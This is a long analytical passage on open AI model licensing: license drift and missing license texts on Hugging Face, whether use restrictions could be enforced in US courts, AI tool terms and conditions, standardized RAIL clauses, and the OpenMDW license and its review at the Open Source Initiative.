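A project's license label that differs from the model's is weak evidence of a breach, because the two licenses may cover different things. Suppose a student writes code that summarizes emails with Llama 4 and puts it on GitHub under the MIT license. The code loads the model by name and includes none of Meta's weights, so anyone who runs it has to download them separately. The student owns the code and can license it however they like, but a study that looks for model names in code would record the project as having replaced Meta's terms with permissive ones.

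If the student's project included a copy of the weights, Meta's rules on notices and credit would apply. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) accept that an application's own code can have a different license as long as the original terms come with it. ScanCode can detect several licenses in one project, so it might well find a copy of Meta's terms in a subfolder, but it can't tell whether the project needed to include them.

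The measured rate of license conflicts depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Applied to the same links, a compatibility table from an earlier study gives a rate of 1.1%, and one based on the European Commission's licensing tool gives 3.2%. Those tables are probably too lenient, since their makers designed them for ordinary software and gave little thought to bans on particular uses. But 84.9% of the conflicts in the 2025 study are cases where permissive terms replaced AI-specific ones. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%.

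Jewitt and colleagues also found that 81.5% of projects using proprietary hosted models had permissive licenses. Nobody would read an MIT label on such a project as an attempt to put the hosted model under MIT, and labels on projects that use open-weight models can often be read the same way.

*Don't Trust the Label* calls the replacement of terms "license laundering", which suggests an intent that the data can't show. The study also acknowledges that it tracks labels, not legal status. People may simply choose the license they always use.

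The loss still matters for accountability because RAIL licenses rely on each person in the chain passing the bans on to the next. Someone who installs a finished application may never learn that the license for the model inside it bans, say, medical decisions, and it is hard to hold people to a term they have never seen.

The 2025 team built a prototype called LicenseRec, which looks for a license that would satisfy the licenses of everything an application uses. It found at least one suitable type of license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Developers could therefore fix most of these conflicts on paper by changing a label, but the figure doesn't show whether any have done so. In the other cases, no available license would work, and the developer would have to switch to a different model. The prototype relies on the labels people have entered, so it would miss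 a model with a strict license that somebody had re-uploaded as MIT.

### Labels without a license text

Permissive licenses have conditions too. Anyone who passes on a copy of an MIT-licensed work must include the copyright notice and the license text, and Apache 2.0 has similar rules. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues reported how often people meet these conditions.

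The study examined 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications, all labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). A license text counted as present if ScanCode matched at least 90% of it. By this test, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models had no license text, compared with about 8% of the applications. Only 3.2% of the models had both the license text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

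Large organizations did no better. Among the 15 most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, 7 of 462 datasets and models had both parts. The design of the two websites is a better explanation than ignorance of the MIT license, since at least some of these companies probably have lawyers who know it. GitHub users expect a separate license file in every project, while Hugging Face displays a license that the uploader enters as a line of metadata.

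The team then took the few models with complete paperwork and checked whether applications kept the copyright notice. Applications kept it in only 121 of 2,104 links between models and applications (5.75%). This figure has the same weakness as the ones on license drift, because an application that downloads a model when it runs may not be distributing a copy, and so may not have to include the notice.

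Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the required text may fall outside the license, leaving the user without permission. This could happen, as courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licenses. But a company that put an MIT label on its own model would have trouble suing someone who relied on that label. The user faces more risk when the uploader didn't own the model and the real owner later comes forward.

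A proper notice names a model's owner and usually the year, which gives auditors a record of where the model came from. If the notice is missing at the source, even a conscientious application developer has nothing to copy, and an auditor has to work out from the code whose model is in the product.

### Would the terms hold up in court?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that even if a developer discovers someone breaking its license, it may have little legal power to stop them. They found no AI developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms, though companies had suspended accounts and the two had personally seen some threaten to enforce their terms.

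The license for Stable Diffusion forbids harassment and other abuse in terms that would cover sexual images of real people made without their consent. People have used the model to make many such images, but Henderson and Lemley know of no lawsuit over them by its developers. San Francisco's City Attorney sued website operators over such images in 2024, but did so under California's business law, so the case didn't need a model license.

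A developer's first problem is that copyright may not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley share this doubt with Chae and colleagues. They add that copyright doesn't protect procedures or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. They distinguish weights from compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers but are protected because they are translations of something a person wrote. The software that runs a model is more likely to be protected by copyright, but users can easily replace it.

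This matters because open-source licenses rely on copyright. They permit copying on certain conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying infringes copyright. If nobody needs permission to copy the weights, losing it makes no difference.

A developer could instead claim breach of contract, but it has to show that the user agreed to one. American courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that were only available through a link on the site. Meta makes people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page. Other people re-upload models without that step, and a contract doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. License drift makes this worse because the license is sometimes changed or missing in these copies, so more users may never have agreed to the original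 terms.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are effectively copyright claims. It can do so even when the work itself has no copyright. Appeals courts disagree about which contract claims it overrides. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, stopped the lyrics website Genius from using its terms to control Google's copying of lyrics that Genius didn't own. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, is more willing to allow contract claims.

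Output clauses look especially vulnerable to legal challenge because they restrict copying of material the developer probably doesn't own. Behavioral-use clauses have a better chance of surviving one. A ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. However, Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their bans on competition long before the clauses that protect the public.

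Some companies may not want to enforce either kind. They train models on text from websites whose own terms often forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could hurt them more than it benefits them. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that computer crime law would help, because someone who removes the safeguards from a model on their own computer already has full access to it and isn't breaking in.

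Their argument is a prediction about American law. They concede that a court might enforce some narrow terms against a user who had clearly agreed to them, so a university lawyer still has reason to be cautious. But the argument undermines the claim that custom licenses make misuse punishable, because a developer relying on its license would have to win on several unsettled legal questions before the court considered the misuse.

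Some users are also beyond the practical reach of any license. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the license explicitly prohibited it. If the allegations are true, the users broke the license, but the ban gave Meta no way to take the model back.

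### A use policy beside a permissive license

An acceptable use policy has an even weaker basis when the developer publishes it alongside a permissive license. Chae and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, most of which are licensed under Apache 2.0.

Apache 2.0 sets conditions for redistribution, such as including notices and a copy of the license, but none of them depends on what the work is used for. A company can therefore use Qwen for something Alibaba's policy forbids and still obey every condition of the license. If Alibaba cited the policy, the company could reply that the license already allowed the use.

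The policy would have to bind the company as a separate contract. An open-source license works without anyone accepting it because it only gives permission, but a user has to agree to a list of prohibitions, or at least have clear notice of it, which Qwen's model cards don't give.

Chae and colleagues also list Google's policy for Gemma as a standalone document, but the conflict doesn't arise for the older Gemma models, because their custom terms incorporate the policy. A separate list of banned uses for Gemma 4 would create the same conflict as Alibaba's.

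The proposed solution is a revised Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction between the two documents, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer has any copyright to license, and it would give evaluators one more text to read.

A developer could also keep Apache 2.0 and make people accept the policy before downloading. That might create a contract with anyone who downloads the model from the developer. But Apache 2.0 allows those people to share the model, and others could then get a copy without seeing the policy.

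### Contracts, gated downloads and reputation

Developers can strengthen their terms without relying on copyright. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends contracts or gated access for rights holders who need people to comply. Gated access requires users to log in and accept the terms before they can download anything.

A download gate gives the developer proof that users agreed to the license and a list of their names. This makes it easier to win a contract claim against someone on the list. It is less useful for tracing misuse, because thousands of people may have downloaded identical weights, and a harmful output doesn't show whose copy produced it. If one person shares the model, everyone else can get it without agreeing to the license. The developer can also turn away researchers it doesn't like, so a measure meant to enforce the license can end up restricting research access.

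An individually negotiated contract is stronger than a standard license because it can name the users, give the developer a right to inspect what they are doing, and set penalties for breaking the rules. A developer can realistically negotiate one with a bank that wants a commercial license, but not with everyone who downloads a free model.

Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse, let users report violations, and give well-documented models more prominence. A site such as Hugging Face can act much faster than a court. Removing a model prevents new downloads from that site, but not the use of copies people already have. Chae and colleagues have no evidence yet on how well these measures would work.

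Reputation and fear of legal costs may be more effective than the law itself. Henderson and Lemley note that a company may obey legally doubtful terms to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep a contract even if no court would enforce it. These pressures work best on organizations with a reputation to protect, such as hospitals and universities, and probably don't work at all on an anonymous person making fake nude images, an imbalance Leigh Dodds warned about.

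A legislature can also give license terms some support. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI providers to make licensees keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, because they think the underlying licenses are so weak. They would prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly, so that the outcome doesn't depend on whether a company chooses to sue. But the duty to stop using the system comes from the statute, which may make it stronger than an ordinary license term.

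### What do developers owe in return?

Standard contracts do much more to protect AI companies than to hold them accountable. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. Newman and Sawicki, both law professors, drew their sample from two lists, one of the fifty most-visited AI websites and one from a technology law firm. Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants read each set.

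| What the terms do | Share of the 86 tools |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 97.7% |
| Let one side change the terms without the other's agreement | 96.5% |
| Exclude whole categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Rule out claims for negligence | 84.9% |
| Fix or cap damages | 83.7% |
| Include an arbitration clause | 54.7% |
| Bar class actions | 51.2% |
| Require confidential proceedings | 15.1% |

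The caps can be very low. Adobe's terms for its image generator Firefly limit damages to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous three months. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $10,000 because of a fault in the product could recover at most $100. Among the tools that used only a fixed sum, caps ranged from $50 to $500.

Hardly anyone will sue if a license caps the company's liability at $100. A low cap can save it money and also keep the public from learning what the company knew about a fault, since lawsuits are one way that information comes out. Arbitration and confidentiality clauses have a similar effect, though arbitration clauses were less common in AI licenses than in an earlier survey of online contracts in other industries, where 66% had them.

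Providers often use their terms to shift responsibility to users. The terms of 75 tools require users to indemnify the provider, usually for breaking the terms or for anything that arises from using the service. Only two providers promised to cover users in some circumstances if the tool's output infringed someone else's copyright.

Of the 86 sets of terms, 76 expressly let only the provider make changes, and over half of the 86 allow changes without meaningful notice. An auditor investigating an incident therefore needs the terms from the day it happened, and the figures in the table may be out of date for some tools.

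American courts enforce many of these clauses, but not in every case. Newman and Sawicki cite research suggesting that even unenforceable terms can discourage people from making a claim. They recommend banning some one-sided terms and penalizing companies that use too many of them.

The study covers the terms of online AI tools, so its percentages don't apply to the licenses of downloadable models. But those licenses also contain disclaimers and indemnities, and they seldom give users much more than the online terms do. Neither the permissive licenses nor those of Meta and NVIDIA require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to fix a reported flaw.

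A $100 cap on liability shouldn't limit claims by people who never accepted the terms. If a chatbot falsely says that a local teacher committed a crime, the teacher has no contract with the provider and so isn't bound by the cap, but would still have to persuade a court that the provider is legally responsible. The provider might then use an indemnity clause to demand the money from whoever typed the prompt.

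The choice of license can affect a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Chae and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models must normally give technical documentation to companies that build on them. Models under a free and open-source license are generally exempt, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A developer that bans harmful uses in a custom license may therefore have to give those companies more information than one that chooses Apache 2.0. A regulator could demand this information, which no user could do under the license alone.

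### What can an auditor learn from a license?

Suppose an auditor is examining an app that tells patients whether they need to see a doctor about their symptoms. The app's code is under the MIT license. The auditor finds that the app loads an open-weight model, traces it through its model page to an older model, and discovers that the older model's license forbids giving medical advice.

The ban shows that the original developer considered medical advice an inappropriate use. The auditor can ask the company whether it knew about the ban and what testing made it think the app was safe anyway. The license may also show whether the company was allowed to change the model and who would pay if a patient sued. If the company distributes the weights inside the app, the auditor can check whether the required terms and notices are there.

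The auditor still couldn't tell from the license whether the advice was good. A model might give excellent or dangerous medical advice whether its license bans medical use or, like Apache 2.0, allows it. The license also wouldn't show how many patients had used the app, what advice they had received, or whether the developer had ever tried to enforce the ban. Answering those questions takes test results and usage records, which the company may have to be persuaded or legally required to hand over.

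The auditor might also be unable to start tracing the model. *Permissive-Washing* found that fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face name the model they came from. If the app's makers had used a re-uploaded copy without that information, the auditor might see only an MIT label and never find the ban.

The auditor also could do little with the license after finding a breach. An auditor is normally not a party to it, and neither are the patients, so only the original developer could bring a claim. The auditor could report the breach to that developer or publish it, but it would be better to take evidence of bad advice to a health regulator, which could act regardless of what the license allowed.

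## What have standard licenses and definitions achieved?

Standard licenses have made the terms of some models shorter and clearer, but nobody has measured whether outside testers do more or better work as a result. Definitions of openness have helped testers less so far, because they only establish which models people may call open and don't give anyone permission to use them.

Some reformers want developers to keep their bans on particular uses but standardize the wording, while others want them to drop the bans and adopt a common permissive license. Either change would reduce the number of licenses, but only dropping the bans would remove the strict clauses that trouble red-teamers.

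### Shared wording for use restrictions

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 for shared wording. They collected 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those for Llama 2 and Falcon, and reduced them to 22 different restrictions. Almost all the licenses banned discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while only some covered health care or military uses. A few clauses had exceptions, and the rest were flat bans.

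The developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed had found it hard to adapt a license. One said licensing was "not our expertise", and interviewees liked the idea of generating the text from a questionnaire. The researchers proposed "standardized customization", in which a developer selects restrictions from a shared list and a program assembles the license. A team releasing a medical model could then restrict medical uses without writing its own terms.

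The license generator went online in March 2024, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers its first 14 months. Users choose whether the release is for research only, open use or proprietary use, and whether the license covers a model, source code, an application or a combination. Every license includes ten mandatory restrictions, and users can add up to 15 more. After the team removed obvious tests, 308 license texts remained, and the research-only type was the most common. Some of these texts may never have accompanied a release.

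The paper reports that users converged on common sets of clauses, but the evidence is weaker than that claim suggests. The mandatory clauses appear in every license because the program adds them. Going by the paper's percentages, users added fewer than three optional clauses on average, and no optional clause appears in more than a quarter of the licenses. The caption of the chart of clause combinations describes users' choices as heterogeneous. Only about half of the users customized the list, which is better evidence that many developers will accept a default.

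Fifteen optional clauses can be combined in 32,768 ways, so the generator could in theory produce far more licenses than developers have written by hand. The generated licenses would still be easier to read, because a tester who knows the 25 standard clauses only has to check which of them a license includes.

McDuff and colleagues also found overlap between licenses that developers had written themselves. Most shared at least 10% of their two-word sequences with some other license, which is a low bar for legal texts on the same subject. They give BigScience's one-line ban on defaming or harassing others and a much longer Gemma clause about harmful content as an example of similar restrictions, but a lawyer would still have to read both.

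### Would the standard clauses allow safety research?

Uniform wording helps safety researchers only if it allows their work, and the generator's clauses vary in how much they allow. The mandatory clause on medical advice makes an exception for internal research with independent oversight, so a university could test how often a model gives dangerous advice if somebody outside the team supervised the work. The optional malware clause mentions "the purpose of harming electronic systems", so it arguably doesn't cover a tester who means no harm. That argument is weaker for Meta's ban on generating malicious code.

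Another mandatory clause could stop useful research. It bans letting a system talk to people on its own unless they first learn that it isn't human and agree to the conversation. A psychologist studying whether a chatbot posing as a person could talk volunteers into a false belief would break the license, even with an ethics board's approval. An exception like the medical one would solve this. Because the clause is standard, the people who run the generator could add the exception to every later license with one change, whereas hundreds of developers who wrote their own licenses would each have to add it themselves.

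### Are use restrictions spreading?

Since January 2024, the number of models with use restrictions seems to have grown by about 70% while their share of licensed models halved. In that month, according to McDuff and colleagues, 45,266 of the 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face (26%) had either a RAIL or the Llama 2 license. The 2025 study found use restrictions on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or about 78,000. The license categories in the two counts may not match exactly.

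Even the early growth is weaker evidence of developers' preferences than the raw count implies. In the 2024 data, image generators were the most common models with use-restricted licenses, mainly because of Stable Diffusion. The restrictions carry over to derivatives, so many people who uploaded a fine-tuned copy had to keep them. RAILs also ranked second by number of models but only fourth by downloads.

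The 2025 study argues that tools to track whether users obey the restrictions are the most urgent need. A code scanner can find a restricted model in a project but can't easily detect what the project uses it for. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its outputs. They worry that without such tools people will become cynical about the licenses.

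Fingerprints would help auditors under any license. An auditor who suspects that a medical app contains a re-uploaded copy of a known model could check with a fingerprint instead of relying on a label that somebody may have changed.

### Safety cards and a revised Apache license

Chae and colleagues propose standardizing three documents. A "safety card" would add safety information to the model card, a standard use policy would list forbidden uses, and a revised Apache 2.0 license would incorporate that policy.

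The safety card addresses a problem that testers have under almost any license. Of the 500 most-downloaded models, 498 had a model card, but the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as "the model may generate harmful content." Those sections gave no test method or examples of failures, so outsiders could not repeat the developer's checks. More popular models were not better documented, and it was much easier to predict the quality of the documentation from who made the model.

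Under the proposal, a developer would disclose which other models had influenced its own, for instance through synthetic training data or distillation. It would also describe how it trained the model's safety behavior and what went wrong under realistic attempts at misuse. An evaluator who learned that two models got their refusals from the same parent model could try the same jailbreak on both. Developers could publish this information with an MIT license, so the card doesn't depend on the rest of the plan.

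The revised license would refer to models and outputs instead of source code, replace the copyright notice with a model card, state whether people may train other models on the outputs, and add a section on training data and prompts. These changes would settle several questions that Apache 2.0 leaves open, but they would also add use restrictions to a license that researchers now value for having none.

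Compulsory disclosures to consumers, such as privacy notices, have a poor record, but Chae and colleagues argue that model cards have more expert readers. They concede that developers may describe their own models too favorably and suggest outside audits as a check. To researchers who fear new restrictions, they reply that explicit policies reduce legal uncertainty by setting clear boundaries and safe harbors. Whether this helps researchers depends on where the boundaries are, since a clear ban on generating malware would also forbid red-teamers from generating it in tests.

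So far this is a proposal, and its effect on misuse is unknown. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates over time between well-governed and poorly governed models, but acknowledge that establishing cause and effect would be difficult.

### What OpenMDW allows

OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's permissive license for models, by contrast has no use restrictions. Michael Dolan, who runs the foundation's legal programs, set out its terms in *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) when he submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative's public mailing list for reviewing licenses.

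The license covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models (including architecture and parameters) and any related data, documentation and software that the developer provides under it. Users may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Anyone who distributes the materials must include the license text and the existing notices. The license puts no conditions on outputs, so it would not stop a team from training a harmful-content classifier on a model's answers and releasing the weights.

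Suppose a university team removes the safety training from an OpenMDW model and publishes the altered copy with the developer's test data and scripts. One license covers all of it, and the team needs no permission. Apache 2.0 would allow the same experiment but require the team to mark the files it had changed. Dolan reports that academics who wanted to release several kinds of material had found it complicated to work out which license applied to each part. A single license is a modest convenience for researchers who publish their own models.

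White notes that if a release contains someone else's code or data, that person's license still applies. OpenMDW makes users solely responsible for clearing such rights, and it doesn't require developers to release more than they choose to.

Version 1.1 of OpenMDW made one substantive change. Under version 1.0, users lost their rights if they filed a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringed a patent. Now they also lose them if they sue for copyright infringement, unless they are responding to a similar suit against them. Dolan attributes the change to feedback from corporate legal teams but doesn't name the companies. NVIDIA, OpenMDW's largest adopter, already had a similar rule in its own licenses.

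### Who has adopted it?

The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the license on May 28 and announced the same day that NVIDIA would use the license for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron model families. Each earlier model in those families keeps its old terms unless NVIDIA changes them.

Arcee AI, a smaller American developer, went further and moved its whole Trinity family to the license, including models it had already released, according to *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*. A researcher comparing an old Trinity model with a new one therefore has only one license to follow, which is not the case for Gemma or Nemotron. Arcee describes Trinity as open from the start, so the move probably simplified the terms more than it loosened them.

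NVIDIA's switch did loosen something, because the company's own 2026 license still required users to indemnify it and OpenMDW does not.

An August 2026 count included 48 groups of model releases under the license, 30 from NVIDIA and 18 from the other 11 groups of publishers. The count is more meaningful than a raw search because it left out other people's compressed copies and conversions, although it comes from the license's own website. The models cover a wide range of uses, from translation and coding to weather and surgery.

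The Linux Foundation wants OpenMDW to become the de facto standard for permissive model licensing, according to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*. It is still far from that, even among the companies that helped develop it. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* lists Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft among those companies, but Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer in August, and Amazon wrote its own license for Ergo in December.

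Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a standard open-source license such as Apache 2.0. He seems to be right about safety research on a typical open-weight model, since both licenses allow testing. OpenMDW has a clearer advantage when a release also includes data, or when a researcher needs an explicit statement about outputs.

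### The dispute at the Open Source Initiative

Dolan submitted version 1.1 on August 13, 2026. Approval would reassure universities and companies whose lawyers accept any license the Initiative has approved, though the license's text would stay the same. As of early December, the Initiative does not appear to have announced a decision.

Fontana's reply in *For Approval* (2026) addressed OpenMDW 1.1's new rule on copyright suits. Apache 2.0 and similar licenses end only a user's patent rights, and only if the user files a patent suit. Under OpenMDW 1.1, a programmer who sued a developer because she believed its model had copied her code would lose her rights to everything in the release, including Python scripts unrelated to her claim. Such a suit is plausible because many open-source programmers already believe that AI companies have misused their work as training data.

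Fontana later added that the boundaries of the "Model Materials" are unclear. If a developer releases several models and their documentation on different websites, a suit over one model might end a user's rights to the others.

Pamela Chestek, the lawyer who had questioned copyleft for models, opposed version 1.1 outright. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but infringing a copyright requires copying. She argued that the rule would therefore punish an innocent copyright owner for objecting to what might be deliberate theft.

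Dolan replied that the owner could still sue and win full damages, and would only have to stop using the model. He doubted that anyone would want to keep building on a model they had described to a court as unlawful. He compared the rule to the lesson of a long fight over Linux, in which the company SCO claimed that the system infringed its rights while still distributing it. He thought an exception for honest plaintiffs would not work because every plaintiff claims to be honest.

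That reply is persuasive for a company that can switch to another model, but much less so for an evaluator, who may need to study this particular model. If a professor joined a lawsuit claiming that a developer's model infringes the copyright in her textbook, she would lose her license to test that model, even though the suit might be the reason she wants to test it. Her experience could also make her a critic the developer would rather avoid.

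Chestek also objected to the sentence that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. She thought a court could read it as a duty, so that a user who failed to investigate the training data would break the license. Dolan answered that the sentence only assigns risk and that Apache 2.0 has similar wording. His reading is more sensible, because few outsiders could investigate the data with only the weights. He conceded that the sentence could have been clearer and offered to explain it in the license's FAQ. Chestek was open to approving version 1.0 if the drafters fixed this point.

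Dolan also cited precedents, including the OCLC Research license, which the Initiative had approved and which Dolan said had a comparable rule. Fontana replied that past approvals don't bind the Initiative and that its review rules require a license to provide "software freedom" as well as meet the Open Source Definition. Simon Phipps, a participant, had already said that version 1.1 failed this test. Dolan quoted a message from another participant, Luis Villa, who complained that the Initiative had never defined "software freedom", which invites endless argument.

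The review shows that even a short permissive license is hard to agree on. None of the objections concerned red teaming, and nobody proposed restricting how people test a model. The disputed rule affects only people who sue a model's developer, which most safety researchers will never do.

### Definitions, tiers and identifiers

The Open Source Initiative finished its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. To qualify, a developer has to publish enough information for others to understand how it built the system. Early drafts called for the training data itself, according to TechTarget, but under the final version, a developer that can't share the data can provide a detailed description instead.

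Very few developers provide this information. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk examined 68 models in May 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, and none of the other 40 qualified as open-source AI.

The definition also affects which licenses are approved, because the Initiative judges licenses designed for AI against both this definition and the older one for software, as McCoy Smith explained in *For Approval* (2026). Two of the ModelGo licenses written by Duan and colleagues are also under review. Approving all three would provide more standard licenses to choose from but, at least at first, would also give testers more texts to learn.

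The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lists the kinds of material a model release can contain and the legal framework that suits each. It serves as a checklist for developers and shows evaluators what a release is missing. Its clearest result so far may be the OpenMDW license, which was developed because people had trouble applying the framework.

In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers published a four-tier scheme for classifying AI models, rejecting a simple division into open and closed. The tiers are Open Source AI with Open Data, Open Source AI, Open Weights AI and Weights Available AI. O'Grady's 40 models split evenly between the last two. A tester can quickly see from the tier that a Weights Available model may have use restrictions, but not what they are. A model with a rule about its name and a model with a ban on publishing test results could both be in that tier, though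 only the ban would stop an evaluator.

SPDX identifiers are short standard names, such as "OpenMDW-1.0", that let a program recognize a license and its version. When Dolan wrote in August, OpenMDW 1.1 was not yet on the official list. Separate identifiers would have spared researchers some trouble with the NVIDIA licenses that shared a title.

A license identifier can be wrong if the person entering it makes a mistake. Cross found that the page for OpenSeek-Small, a Chinese model, had at times named one license while the file in the same folder contained another, OpenMDW. McDuff and colleagues add that developers save their licenses as text files, Markdown or Word documents, which makes them hard to search in bulk. A program that compared the label with the file would catch many mismatches, even without agreement on what "open" means.

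### Publication, adoption and benefit

Supporters of these efforts tend to cite publication or adoption as success, but neither shows that evaluators are better off.

| Effort | Published | Adoption | Benefit to evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL license generator | March 2024 | 308 licenses in 14 months | Uniform clauses, one with a research exception; effect on testing unmeasured |
| Safety card, use policy and revised Apache license | 2026 | Still a proposal | Better test records if developers used the card |
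| OpenMDW | 2025, version 1.1 in May 2026 | 48 groups of releases by August 2026 | Clear permission to test, alter and share; effect on testing unmeasured |
| Open Source AI Definition | Late 2024 | None of 40 models in RedMonk's survey | Would reveal more about training if developers met it |
| Model Openness Framework | Before OpenMDW | Unclear | A checklist of what a release lacks |
| G7 tiers | June 2026 | Too early to judge | A rough warning about use restrictions |
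| SPDX identifiers | OpenMDW 1.0 listed, 1.1 pending in August 2026 | In use for many software licenses | Tell versions apart if the labels are right |

Better evidence could come from asking university lawyers how long they take to approve a test under OpenMDW and under a custom license, or from counting the altered copies of Nemotron models that researchers published before and after the switch. The counts would need careful interpretation, because NVIDIA changed its own terms several months before the switch and new models attract more attention regardless of license.

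One older case comes closer to showing a practical effect. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, first released its Dolma training data under a license with use restrictions, then switched to an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch enabled it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0. Outsiders can now study the weights and the training data together. However, the institute owned both, so it could lift the restrictions by itself.

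### What permissive terms give up

Supporters of use restrictions argue that without them, developers have no legal response when someone misuses a model. McDuff and colleagues point out that legislation is slow and tends to be general, while developers know the flaws of their own systems. An error-prone translation model may be fine for holiday messages but dangerous for medical records. Its developer could forbid the medical use years before any legislature considered the matter.

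Under Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, the same developer could warn people about medical records but couldn't use the license to stop a hospital that ignored the warning. Under a RAIL, it could threaten to enforce the license, and the threat might work even if the developer would struggle in court.

Permissive terms give researchers certainty because they contain no bans to interpret. They also depend less on unsettled law. Dolan told TechTarget that weights are "basically data" with no copyrightable work in them. If he is right, a license that forbids uses loses much of its legal basis, while a permissive one loses very little because users never needed the permission.

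McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's makers moved from use restrictions to an open-source license, then returned to use restrictions. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licenses but adds guidance asking users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. Because that guidance isn't legally binding, red-teamers can follow its intent without worrying about its exact wording.

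Governments have not settled the matter either. PEReN, a French government center for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose license still prohibits unethical uses. The EU's AI Act exempts many developers from some documentation duties only if they use a free and open-source license. A developer would have a hard time choosing a license that satisfies both.

The two sides could compromise on a license that bans malware but explicitly allows generating it in a secure test to measure or report a weakness. The generator's medical clause shows that such wording is practical. The Open Source Initiative would still reject the license because it restricts uses, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a secure test, a problem safe harbors also face. But researchers would be much better off than under Llama 4's terms, and the developer would keep its right to object to criminals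 using its model.

The case for keeping restrictions is strongest for specialized models, such as those that read X-rays, because their users are fairly easy to identify and the developer may know exactly where the model fails. The case is weaker for a general chatbot that anyone can download anonymously.
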